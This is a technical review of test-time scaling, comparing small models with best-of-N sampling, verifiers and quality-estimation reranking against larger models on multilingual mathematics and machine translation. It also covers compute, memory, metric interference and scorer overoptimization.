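Son and colleagues suggest that the generators write few good candidates for hard problems outside English, so the verifier has few good answers to choose from. The 7B model's larger gain on AIME24 is consistent with this explanation. Coverage in each language would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it. If coverage with eight answers rose in Bengali but accuracy did not, the problem would be the verifier.

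The only experiment on the verifier compares the 72B PRM with a 7B one in 14 languages, and the larger one does better. But two of the three columns in one of the 72B tables match the 7B table digit for digit, so at least one of the two tables contains a copying mistake. The experiment also varies only the verifier's size, not its training languages.

Other work suggests that the verifier's training matters. Rajaee, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-L*, trained a reward model to rank answers to the same question across languages. This improved mathematical accuracy substantially more than ranking answers within one language. English also gained, especially with few samples. So answers in different languages include correct ones that sampling in a single language misses. Gupta and Srikumar (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation*,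 found that sampling also helps outside mathematics, and stressed that the verifier has to suit the task.

A third possibility is that the model misunderstands the question. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, which reasons mostly in English whatever the language of the question. They inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of its reasoning. On easy problems in Swahili, accuracy rose from 29.3 to 88.0 percent. Across ten languages it rose from 81.1 to 91.9 percent, and in English it hardly changed. Taking the answer from the reasoning instead of the final response made little difference, so the errors did not come from switching back to the user's language.

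This would explain why sampling helps so little in some languages. A model that misreads a question will probably misread it in most samples, so each attempt has almost no chance of being correct, and a verifier can't fix that. To address this, Kang and colleagues detect likely misreadings and translate only those questions. They translated about a fifth of the questions and raised the average to 88.0 percent, although they used a larger model, GPT-4.1, for the translation.

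### Larger models

Son and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for models of 70B or more. In *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling*, Yong, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025) put the threshold for benefiting from longer thinking at 3B. They ran s1.1 models from 1.5B to 32B on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in English and ten other languages. Outside English, raising the thinking limit from 500 to 8,000 tokens added 9.4 points for the 14B model but at most 1.8 for the 1.5B model.

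The two studies conflict less than they seem to. MGSM is much easier than AIME24, and a limit of 500 tokens cuts off many answers the model would otherwise finish. Adding "Wait" raised the 14B model's average only from 80.9 to 81.0 percent. So most of the gain comes from letting the model finish its answers, as Wu found for s1 in English.

Yong and colleagues also publish average response lengths, which allow a rough matched-FLOPs comparison. The FLOPs column assumes 2 per parameter per token.

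| Model | Tokens per answer | FLOPs | English | Swahili | Average of 11 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 1.5B | 8,227 | 2.5 × 10^13 | 66.8% | 1.6% | 43.3% |
| s1.1 3B | 4,813 | 2.9 × 10^13 | 82.0% | 10.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 366 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 84.0% | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| s1.1 7B | 3,767 | 5.3 × 10^13 | 88.8% | 21.6% | 72.2% |
| s1.1 14B | 1,913 | 5.4 × 10^13 | 92.8% | 55.6% | 80.9% |

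In English, the 3B thinking model comes within two points of the 32B model that doesn't reason at length, using slightly more compute. In Swahili, it is 44 points behind. The 7B and 14B thinking models use the same compute, and the gap between them is 4 points in English and 34 in Swahili. The token counts are averages over all the languages, so compute is only approximately matched within any one language. At least on these problems, small models fall much further behind larger ones outside English, and longer reasoning doesn't make up the difference.

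Yong and colleagues report that a 14B model can beat models twice its size, and it does beat the two they name. One is a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored 14.4 percent in Telugu, while the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B scored 56.4 percent. They suspect that training on 800,000 examples in English and Chinese made the distilled model forget other languages. The other, Google's Gemma 3 27B, was only about a point behind the 14B model and used less than half the compute.

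Results on Son and colleagues' translated AIME24 show how much training matters. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives its largest model an average score across the 55 languages of 32.4 percent without thinking and 80.8 percent with it. That gain is slightly larger than the one in English, where the score rose from 40.1 to 85.7 percent. Size alone doesn't produce high multilingual scores. A 70B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.0 percent in English and 29.3 percent on the multilingual version, while the 32B Qwen3 model scored 81.4 and 75.0 percent.

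Thinking also lets some Qwen3 models match larger ones that answer directly. In *x1* (2026), the 14B model with thinking scored 82.6 percent on ten MGSM languages, and the 32B model without it scored 80.5. The scores are reported without token counts, so they don't show which model used less compute. The comparison of one long chain with several short ones at equal budgets hasn't yet been done for larger models, but *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) is a study protocol from October for running it across languages.

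## Best-of-N in translation: Qwen2.5 from 3B to 72B

The multilingual problems had answers that a program could check, but in translation a QE model has to choose among the candidates. In September 2025, Tan and colleagues published the first systematic test of how much this improves a small model's translations. They gave the same texts to Qwen2.5 models with 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B parameters, sampled up to 1,024 candidates per text, and kept the one that KIWI22, the 0.5B QE model, scored highest.

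The texts come from the 2024 benchmark of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a yearly contest for translation systems. Six of the seven language pairs have plenty of training text: English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese. The seventh, English into Icelandic, has far less. Tan and colleagues did no fine-tuning and used one fixed prompt and a temperature of 1.0.

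They graded the chosen translations against human reference translations, using several automatic metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BLEU | How many short word sequences the translation shares with the reference |
| ChrF++ | The same overlap, mostly in sequences of characters |
| COMET22 and XCOMET | A neural network's prediction of how people would rate the translation |
| MetricX | A neural network's estimate of the errors, as a negative number (closer to zero is better) |
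| Remedy | A neural network's score, learned from human preferences between translations |

Tan and colleagues never graded with KIWI22, because a metric used to select translations will also score those translations highly. But COMET22 and XCOMET belong to the same family of metrics, so they may share some of KIWI22's errors.

### English to Chinese

The table gives their English-Chinese scores, which don't include the 32B model. The last column was calculated for this report using their cost formula, including the QE model. It assumes that prompts are as long as the translation and sets one answer from the 72B model to 1.

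| Model | Candidates | BLEU | Remedy | MetricX | XCOMET | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 1 | 30.4 | 62.55 | −3.50 | 70.94 | 0.04 |
| 3B | 8 | 31.7 | 65.25 | −2.84 | 74.72 | 0.24 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 31.7 | 65.82 | −2.58 | 77.70 | 28 |
| 7B | 1 | 35.2 | 64.59 | −3.10 | 73.62 | 0.10 |
| 7B | 8 | 35.8 | 66.60 | −2.52 | 77.00 | 0.49 |
| 7B | 1,024 | 35.4 | 67.01 | −2.31 | 79.12 | 57 |
| 14B | 1 | 37.5 | 66.75 | −2.61 | 76.36 | 0.19 |
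| 14B | 8 | 38.0 | 67.43 | −2.31 | 79.06 | 0.93 |
| 14B | 1,024 | 37.7 | 67.54 | −2.16 | 80.12 | 107 |
| 72B | 1 | 40.6 | 67.33 | −2.53 | 77.33 | 1 |
| 72B | 8 | 40.9 | 67.96 | −2.27 | 79.46 | 4.6 |
| 72B | 1,024 | 40.6 | 68.04 | −2.14 | 80.90 | 520 |

Sampling raised every neural score at every model size, and much of the gain came early. For the 3B model, the first eight candidates brought 83 percent of the total gain on Remedy, 72 percent on MetricX and 56 percent on XCOMET. XCOMET kept rising the longest. For the 72B model, it gained 1.4 points between 8 and 1,024 candidates, while Remedy gained less than 0.1. Because XCOMET is related to the selector, some of that late rise may come from shared errors rather than better translations.

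Whether a small model matches the 72B model's single answer depends on the metric. With 1,024 candidates, the 3B model does better than that answer on XCOMET, nearly as well on MetricX and worse on Remedy. The 7B model matches it on MetricX with only eight candidates, but still does worse on Remedy with 1,024.

The small models stayed far behind the larger ones on BLEU. Across the six high-resource pairs, no smaller model passed a larger one on BLEU or ChrF++, and both scores fell slightly after about 16 to 32 candidates. These metrics reward matching the wording of one reference, so a good translation in different words scores low. They are therefore poor evidence against sampling, but this doesn't show that the neural metrics are right.

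Tan and colleagues also compared sampling with reinforcement learning, which uses extra compute once, in training, instead of on every sentence. They trained Qwen2.5 models to score highly on KIWI-XL, a 3.5B QE model, and had them produce one translation per sentence. A plain 3B model with eight candidates beat the 3B model trained on the QE score alone on all metrics, though the paper reports this result for the trained models in general. A 3B model trained on a mix of the QE score and BLEU beat sampling on BLEU (34.3 against 31.7) and ChrF++. The trained 7B model also beat eight candidates from the plain 7B model on MetricX and XCOMET, though its BLEU fell to 27.8. For large translation jobs, training on the selector's score can give similar neural scores at about a fifth of the compute per sentence.

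### What the same compute buys

The exchange formula gives the number of candidates each smaller model can generate with the compute the 72B model uses for one answer, again assuming the prompt is as long as the translation.

| Generator | Size ratio | Candidates, free scoring | Candidates, with KIWI22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 24 | 47 | 35 |
| 7B | 10.3 | 20 | 17 |
| 14B | 5.1 | 9.3 | 8.7 |
| 32B | 2.25 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

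Although KIWI22 is small, scoring with it reduces the number of candidates the 3B model can generate by a quarter, because KIWI22 has to process the source along with each translation. It barely reduces the number for the 14B model.

The 3B model falls far short of the 72B model on this budget. Even with 1,024 candidates, about 30 times what the budget allows, it trails on two of the three neural metrics in the table. One answer from the 14B model also uses less compute than eight candidates from the 3B model and scores higher on every metric. The 7B model comes closer to the 72B model. If its XCOMET score rises steadily with each doubling between the published points, it would reach about 77.3 with 16 candidates, matching the 72B model, but it would still trail on Remedy.

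Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models usually give better quality for the same compute, and the table supports this, particularly for larger budgets. The 72B model with eight candidates beats the 7B model with 1,024 on every metric and uses a twelfth of the compute. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in grade-school mathematics, where the best model size grew with the budget.

The 14B model is the exception. With eight candidates, it uses 93 percent of the compute of one 72B answer and scores higher on all three neural metrics, though not on BLEU or ChrF++. Tan and colleagues put the useful range at 8 to 16 candidates and say that this takes slightly less compute than the 72B model. That is true for eight candidates, but 16 take about 1.8 times the compute of the 72B model unless the prompt is around three times as long as the translation.

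The 14B model's advantage also depends on sampling the 72B model only once. Eight candidates from the 72B model use as much compute as about 43 from the 14B model. By the same estimate, which assumes that scores climb steadily, the 14B model with 43 candidates would be roughly level with the 72B model with eight on MetricX and XCOMET, and half a point behind on Remedy.

The result may reflect these particular models more than their size. Tan and colleagues find that the 14B model does about as well as the 32B model on the automatic metrics, which suggests that the 14B model is unusually strong for its size or the 32B model unusually weak.

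### Memory

The case for the 14B model is stronger on memory. It needs about 28 GB, against 144 GB for the 72B model. The scorer, KIWI22, adds little; for comparison, the Qwen team lists 0.97 GB for its own 0.5B model. In the Llemma comparison, the large verifier eliminated the 7B model's memory advantage, but here the 14B model and KIWI22 fit together on one 80 GB processor, while the 72B model needs at least two.

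Tan and colleagues describe the small model with sampling as the slower option that fits in limited memory. They didn't compare it with a compressed large model. Qwen lists the 0.5B model at 0.48 GB when compressed to four bits per parameter, about half the uncompressed figure. At four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, the weights of a 72B model would take 36 GB, not far above the 28 GB of the uncompressed 14B model. Compression can lower quality, so it is an open question whether the compressed large model or the small model with sampling translates better.

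### Human ratings

For English to Japanese, four bilingual annotators rated 50 text segments per model size using Error Span Annotation (ESA), in which they marked the errors in each translation and gave it an overall score from 0 to 100. Tan and colleagues collected ratings only for 1 and 1,024 candidates. The human reference translations averaged 73.5.

| Model | Mean, 1 candidate | Mean, 1,024 candidates | Gain | Median, 1 candidate | Median, 1,024 candidates |
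|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 | 46.6 | 62.5 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 | 64.1 | 73.5 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 | 69.5 | 73.9 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 | 74.4 | 78.5 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that sampling improves translations and not just metric scores. The gains of the three smaller models are too large to be noise, but those of the two largest are less certain, because a mean over 50 segments has a standard error of about 3 points if ratings vary by about 20 points from segment to segment.

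The paper says that small models with 1,024 candidates "consistently" outperform larger models with one. Among the ten possible pairings of the five sizes, the smaller model has the higher mean rating in seven, two of them by less than half a point, and the higher median rating in four. The 3B model clearly beats the 7B model and beats the 14B model by two points on the mean, but it is well below the 32B and 72B models. The 7B model beats the 14B model and roughly ties the 32B model.

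The 72B model scores 69.4 with a single answer. The 14B model ties it at 69.8, and the 32B model beats it at 73.0. But on medians, no smaller model reaches the 72B model's single-answer score. When all five models sample 1,024 candidates, larger models score higher, and the gap between 3B and 72B is about half what it is with one answer each.

None of these wins is at equal compute. By the same formula, 1,024 candidates from the 14B model take 107 times as much compute as one answer from the 72B model, and 1,024 from the 32B model take 235 times as much. The annotators didn't rate the 14B model with eight candidates, so only automatic metrics support the one case in which a smaller model seemed to win at equal FLOPs. With one answer each, the annotators also rated the 14B model seven points below the 32B model, whereas the two models' scores on the automatic metrics were about equal.

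### Icelandic

In English-to-Icelandic translation, sampling more candidates made the output worse. BLEU and ChrF++ fell significantly as N grew for every model except the 72B, while all the neural metrics kept rising. Tan and colleagues looked at the outputs and found that the models often slipped into other languages, mainly Chinese.

They print one example, a passage about oversight of jails, with the winning candidate at each N:

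| Candidates | KIWI22 score | Winning translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.36 | Garbled Icelandic with some English |
| 256 | 0.41 | Garbled Icelandic with a long stretch of Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.80 | Chinese, apart from the first two letters |

The final output is a fluent Chinese translation of the English. KIWI22 gave it by far the highest score, although it is useless to an Icelandic reader.

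Drawing more samples makes a rare correct answer easier to find, but it also raises the chance of drawing a rare mistake that the selector overrates. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand comes out in Chinese, and that the QE model picks it whenever it appears. This would spoil 0.8 percent of translations with eight candidates and 64 percent with 1,024.

A language identification program could remove the Chinese candidates, but the Icelandic ones that won at smaller N are gibberish, so the generator would still have to write at least one decent translation. The 72B model's overlap scores didn't fall, which suggests that it can write Icelandic well enough to avoid the problem. Son and colleagues similarly found that small models were further behind in mathematics in languages other than English. The translation paper tests only one low-resource pair, so it is unclear how often this happens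 elsewhere.

### Kaze-MT at the 2025 contest

Two of the Amsterdam researchers then entered Kaze-MT, a large-scale version of best-of-N, in the 2025 WMT contest. *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes the system, which translates Japanese into Chinese. Kaze-MT splits each document into paragraphs, samples 512 candidates per paragraph from the 72B Qwen2.5 model, and ranks them with each of three QE models, which have 0.5B, 9B and 13B parameters. The candidate with the best average rank wins. Averaging ranks avoids combining scores that are on different scales.

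Tan and Monz chose 512 samples because, in the earlier curves, their quality was very close to that of 1,024 for half the compute. By the compute formula, the three scorers add about 60 percent to the compute for generation, and the full pipeline still uses about 400 times as much compute as a single answer from the same model.

Kaze-MT came fourth of 41 systems in the automatic ranking, ahead of GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Tan and Monz acknowledge that three of the five metrics in that ranking are related to the ones used to pick its translations. Kaze-MT came third on XCOMET. The other two metrics use language models as judges, and it came seventh on both.

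Human annotators ranked Kaze-MT lower still. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that professional annotators rated the systems. For Japanese to Chinese, WMT (2025) lists the MQM method, in which annotators mark each error and subtract points for it. Kaze-MT scored −8.6, placing it between 8th and 13th once the organizers allowed for statistical uncertainty. The human translation scored −3.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro −4.4, Claude 4 −5.9, GPT-4.1 −6.2 and DeepSeek-V3 −8.1. Qwen3-235B, a newer and larger model, scored −10.9.

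Three smaller systems also beat the 72B model with 512 candidates: Algharb (14B) with −5.8, Shy-hunyuan-MT (7B) with −6.1 and Wenyiil (14B) with −6.9. So a 7B model can translate better than a much larger one, though not necessarily with less compute at inference, since its developers may have sampled heavily too. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Quit While You're Ahead*, note that nearly all the top systems in recent WMT contests use reranking, either while translating or to prepare training data.

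The contest doesn't show how much the 512 candidates helped, because nobody entered the same 72B model with only one candidate. Tan and Monz also submitted a 14B version, which would have tested the effect of model size, but the organizers left it out of both rankings.

### Qwen3, 4B against 32B

In *Ladders in Chaos*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026; not the Wu of the Llemma experiments) tested newer models of two sizes, Qwen3 4B and 32B, on translation from English into Chinese, German, Russian, Dutch, Romanian and Arabic. They sampled up to 30 candidates and chose among them with KIWI-XL. They report MetricX as a positive number, so lower is better here.

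| Model and method | COMET | MetricX | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one answer | 78.42 | 5.69 | 0.13 |
| 4B, best of 30 independent candidates | 81.46 | 4.16 | 5.2 |
| 4B, best of 30 successive revisions | 81.42 | 3.84 | 7 |
| 32B, one answer | 81.33 | 3.98 | 1 |
| 32B, one answer and one revision, no scorer | 82.11 | 3.40 | 1.5 |
| 32B, best of 30 independent candidates | 83.47 | 3.01 | 19 |

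The compute column is again calculated for this report from the cost formula, with one answer from the 32B model set to 1. With thirty candidates, the 4B model matches the 32B model on COMET and is slightly behind on MetricX. Generating them takes about twice the compute of the 32B model's answer. Scoring them takes even more, because KIWI-XL has 3.5B parameters, nearly as many as the generator, and processes the source as well as the translation. In total, the 4B model needs about five times the compute for a near tie. With equal compute, it could generate and score only five candidates.

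Wu and colleagues also tested sequential sampling, in which the model sees its previous translation and is asked for a better one. The 4B model does better this way on MetricX and slightly beats the 32B model's single answer on both metrics. But the same method helps the 32B model with less compute. When the 32B model revises its translation once, without a scorer, it beats every 4B result in the table at 1.5 times the compute of a single answer.

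Volunteers compared 100 pairs of the 32B model's translations per language. They found the best of 30 revisions more fluent, but the best of 30 independent candidates more accurate. The revised translations got better MetricX scores, but these may hide a loss of accuracy, which matters because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't easily spot a mistake in a fluent translation.

The small model looks better on GPU time than on FLOPs. Thirty independent candidates from the 4B model took 20 minutes per language on two GPUs, or 0.7 GPU-hours. The 32B model took four hours on four GPUs, or 16 GPU-hours, although it has only eight times the parameters. A single answer from the 32B model would therefore take at least half a GPU-hour, about the same as 24 candidates from the 4B model. The smaller model left enough memory to process 40 requests at once instead of eight. These times don't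 include KIWI-XL, and the setups may not have been tuned for speed.

### How many candidates a sentence needs

All of these experiments give every sentence the same number of candidates, but many sentences need fewer. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) sampled 1,024 translations per sentence from four small models and measured how many candidates each sentence needed to reach 95 percent of its total gain. For a 2B model specialized in translation, about 60 percent of sentences needed 128 or fewer, while many others kept improving.

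They then looked for signals that predict this, much as Snell and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of a mathematics question. With a QE model as the selector, the generator's uncertainty about its first translation correlated moderately with how much a sentence would gain (0.35 to 0.43), but almost not at all with how many candidates it would need (0.08 at most).

Stopping when the scores settle requires no prediction. QUIT, a method from Chen and colleagues, generates eight candidates at a time and tracks the best score so far. After every eight batches, it stops if that score has changed by at most 0.001. They tested it on an 8B general model and two translation models across 19 language pairs, with a limit of 512 candidates. With a QE model as the selector, QUIT made the whole process 3.4 to 4.1 times faster, with little or no loss on most metrics.

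On the 2024 texts, stopping early helped even the strongest generator, Hy-MT2. On a scale where zero means no errors, a language model judge scored its translations −2.06 with QUIT and −2.37 with all 512 candidates. The extra candidates mostly gave the QE model more chances to pick a worse translation.

The saving comes almost entirely from generating fewer candidates. When Chen and colleagues timed another selection method, which compares the candidates with one another, generating 512 candidates took 53.5 seconds per text and choosing among them took 1.4 seconds. But early stopping does little for a small model in a matched-FLOPs comparison, because QUIT can't stop before 64 candidates with these settings, and the FLOPs limit allows the 14B model only about nine.

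The generator's training made a larger difference than the number of candidates. On the harder 2025 texts, the general model, Qwen3-8B, scored −18.2 from the same judge with all 512 candidates. TranslateGemma, a 12B model specialized in translation, scored −7.0 with about a fifth of the compute, using a version of QUIT that stops sooner.

The Amsterdam group has since moved from many candidates to more careful selection. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) generate only eight successive translations with each of two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini then compares the candidates in pairs, in both orders, which takes 142 comparisons per text. Each comparison includes the source and two translations, so Gemini's total input for judging is roughly 27 times as long as all the candidates combined.

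The researchers chose this method after testing how well different scorers rank eight translations of the same text. KIWI22's rankings had a correlation of 1.6 percent with human rankings for English to Chinese and 2.2 percent for English to Russian, where 100 percent means the same order and zero means no relation. Those translations came from different systems, many of them strong. For the Japanese ratings, KIWI22 instead selected among samples from one model, and the gain over a single translation was largest when the model was weak.

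## Choosing the best translation: how the scoring model limits the gain

KIWI22 can rank strong systems poorly and still improve a weak model's translations, because the gain from best-of-N depends on both how good the scorer is and how much the candidates differ. A translation scorer has to detect differences in quality that may be small, whereas a verifier in mathematics only has to pick out a right answer.

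### The expected gain

Suppose that the quality of the candidates for one sentence follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The scores also follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of r with quality. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average then has an expected quality of r × s above average. Best-of-N takes the highest score among N candidates, which is m standard deviations above average, where m depends only on N. The expected gain over one random candidate is therefore

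r × s × m

The table shows the gain on a 100-point quality scale when s is 10.

| Candidates | m | Gain, r = 0.2 | Gain, r = 0.4 | Gain, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 4.1 | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 5.2 | 10.4 | 20.8 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 6.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 |

Doubling r doubles the gain at any N. Going from 8 to 1,024 candidates takes 128 times as much generation but multiplies the gain by only 2.3. To match a larger model's single answer, a small model's gain has to be at least as large as the gap in quality between the two models' average translations. With r = 0.4 and s = 10, closing a gap of 5 points takes six candidates, a gap of 10 takes about 100, and a gap of 15 takes more than 6,000.

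A perfect scorer would gain s × m, so a real one recovers a share r of the possible gain. *Sampling headroom is not selection gain* (2026), a paper on video models, proves that this share is the same for every N. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares the rule with real scores from a language model judge. The correlation r was 0.27, so the rule predicts that the judge would recover 27 percent of the possible gain, but it recovered only 21 percent. The paper attributes the gap to frequent tied scores and to quality differences that don't follow a normal distribution.

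Translation gains also depart from the formula, under which the first eight candidates should bring 44 percent of the gain from 1,024. For the 3B model that Tan and colleagues tested, they brought more than half on every neural metric. Translation quality may have an upper limit, which the normal distribution lacks, or KIWI22 may be less reliable for the translations it scores highest.

### Systematic errors

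The formula assumes that the scorer's errors are random, so it fails when the scorer consistently overrates one kind of bad translation, as KIWI22 did with Chinese output in the Icelandic test. Iyengar proves a version of this for answers that are either right or wrong. As N grows, the chance of returning a right answer approaches the share of right answers among the candidates with the very highest scores, however accurately the scorer rates the others.

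Suppose that 60 percent of a model's candidates get low scores, and a fifth of these are acceptable. Another 39.9 percent get high scores, and four-fifths of these are acceptable. The remaining 0.1 percent get the top score but are in the wrong language. Best-of-N then returns an acceptable translation 44 percent of the time with one candidate, 78 percent with eight and 29 percent with 1,024. A correlation between score and quality over all candidates would hardly reflect the 0.1 percent that causes the drop.

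*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) finds the same weakness among the items a language model scores highest. When GPT-4o was the scorer, its highest-scoring items had worse human ratings than the average item in half of the tests. This never happened when a human rater was the scorer.

### Reranking and minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers chose among candidates long before they used large language models. Their usual method was beam search, which returns the most probable translation it finds according to the translation model. Searching harder doesn't help much, because the most probable translation is often not a good one, and is sometimes an empty string. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a German sentence saying that an outbreak came "mit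 Ansage". Beam search produced "with announcement", while a human translator wrote "predictably", to which the model gave a far lower probability.

Reranking chooses a translation using a separate scorer instead of the model's probability, as Tan and colleagues do with KIWI22. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding compares the candidates with each other, so it needs no QE model. It uses a metric that normally compares a translation with a human reference, and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. For example, if the similarity is 0.8 between candidates A and B, 0.3 between A and C, and 0.4 between B and C, the averages are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.35 for C, so MBR returns B.

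MBR decoding is the closest thing translation has to majority voting. An odd candidate, such as one in the wrong language, usually has little in common with the rest, so it isn't chosen. But MBR fails, as voting does, when most candidates share a mistake. It also requires many more comparisons, about a million for 1,000 candidates.

Freitag and colleagues tested MBR with 1,000 candidates per sentence and several similarity metrics. When MBR used BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, professional translators found fewer errors in its output than in beam search output. For English to German, the error score fell from 2.03 to 1.66, where one minor error counts as 1. BLEU also fell, from 34.3 to 25.4, so a drop in BLEU doesn't prove that selection has made translations worse. MBR overtook beam search on BLEURT with only 8 to 13 candidates, and its score was still rising at 1,000.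 Comparing each of the 1,000 candidates with just five others was enough for a large improvement on BLEURT.

The gain depended on generator size. For a 375M-parameter model, MBR raised human ratings from 4.47 to 4.67 on a scale of 0 to 6. For a 93M-parameter model, it lowered them from 4.31 to 3.55, although BLEURT scores rose slightly. Freitag and colleagues conclude that the small model's candidates were too poor to serve as references for one another.

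Reranking the larger model's 1,000 samples with two QE models instead lowered human ratings to 4.05 and 3.44, both below beam search. Some of the selected translations had little to do with the source sentence. MBR would penalize such a candidate for being unlike the others, but a QE model scores each candidate separately.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues, 2022) compared reranking and MBR on four test sets, with up to 200 candidates for reranking and 50 for MBR. People rated the translations from 1 to 5.

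| Selection method | English–German, large model | English–Russian, large model | English–German, small model | English–French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| Reranking with one QE model | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Reranking with a weighted mix | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Weighted mix, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

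Reranking with one QE model lowered the human rating on every test set but raised the score on COMET, a metric closely related to that model. A weighted mix of four QE models and the generator's own probability beat beam search every time. COMET scores generally rose with more candidates, but BLEU scores fell for the larger models.

The small models gained most here, unlike the one that Freitag and colleagues tested. One likely reason is that the small models' candidates came from beam search, which produced fewer very bad translations than unrestricted sampling would have. When Fernandes and colleagues used unrestricted samples, most selection methods did much worse than ordinary beam search.

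These older studies also use a stronger baseline than Tan and colleagues, who compare best-of-N with one random sample at a temperature of 1.0. A random sample is usually worse than the output of beam search, so part of their gain may only recover the quality lost by sampling. They also sampled their 72B model this way, which gave the smaller models an easier target than careful decoding would have.

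MBR's comparisons also show how much the candidates for a sentence differ. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues found that this difference was generally the best predictor of which sentences would gain from doubling the number of candidates, as the s in the formula suggests. They used the same metric, COMET22, both to choose and to grade translations, which probably makes the gains look more predictable than they are.

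### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. It occurs when researchers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. The interference can be direct, when the metric chooses the output, as in best-of-N and MBR, or indirect, when the metric influences the model's training, for example by selecting the training data.

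For the direct case, 20 translations per sentence were sampled from Tower-v2, a 7B translation model, and one was chosen by minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding with different metrics. These are the English-Chinese scores. MetricX is reported here as a positive error score, so lower is better.

| Selection method | BLEU | ChrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, no selection | 44.5 | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 1.40 |
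| MBR with BLEU | 44.3 | 43.0 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 1.43 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.2 | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.1 | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 1.29 |

Selecting translations with COMET produces the highest COMET score but slightly lowers the BLEURT score, and the reverse is true when selecting with BLEURT. A rise of more than one COMET point would normally mean that people prefer the new system more than 90 percent of the time, but the same rise is much weaker evidence when COMET was used to select the translations. Language model judges have this problem too. Selecting with Prometheus 2, a 7B judge, raised the Prometheus 2 score but lowered the scores on translation metrics.

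Most of the disagreement between COMET and ChrF came from about a third of the sentences, on which COMET rose while ChrF fell. The two metrics moved in the same direction on most of the others. Pombal and colleagues compared COMET's gains with human ratings and also found them inflated. At the 2024 WMT contest, a Tower-v2 system that used MBR with COMET came first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in the human rankings.

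The usual precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for selection, but this only partly works. COMET and BLEURT scores have a correlation of 0.75, and selection with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less than selection with COMET did. Interference was milder when it was indirect, through the choice of training data. A 2B model trained on data chosen by a QE model scored better than one trained on random data on most metrics, and on BLEU in every case. But each QE model gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which selection was best.

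Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust. They train a simple regression model to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on four other metrics, using only translations that no metric helped to choose. For the system that used COMET for selection, they then replace the COMET scores with the model's predictions. If COMET gives a translation 89, but translations with similar scores on the other metrics usually get 86 from COMET, the corrected score is 86.

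MintAdjust improved only slightly on uncorrected COMET. On the 2024 contest data, both had an agreement of 0.828 with human rankings of systems, where 1 is perfect. Among the strongest systems, MintAdjust reached 0.685 and COMET 0.678. A version that used only metrics with access to a human reference, and learned from many systems, reached 0.866. The correction can't remove errors that all the metrics share, because its inputs come from the same family of models.

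### Over-optimizing the scorer

Interference makes gains look larger than they are. Pushed far enough, selection can also lower the true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. They treated one reward model as the true standard, trained others to imitate it, and selected answers with the imitations. For best-of-N, the true reward followed

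d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the scorer, and d measures how far selection shifts the output away from the model's usual answers. For best-of-N, d is the square root of ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.10 for 8 candidates and 2.44 for 1,024.

The first term, α × d, grows almost exactly in proportion to m in the gain formula. The second term is the loss from the scorer's systematic errors, and it grows faster. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.80 with 8 candidates, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and falls to 0.95 with 1,024. The scorer's own score rises throughout, so it cannot be used to detect the peak.

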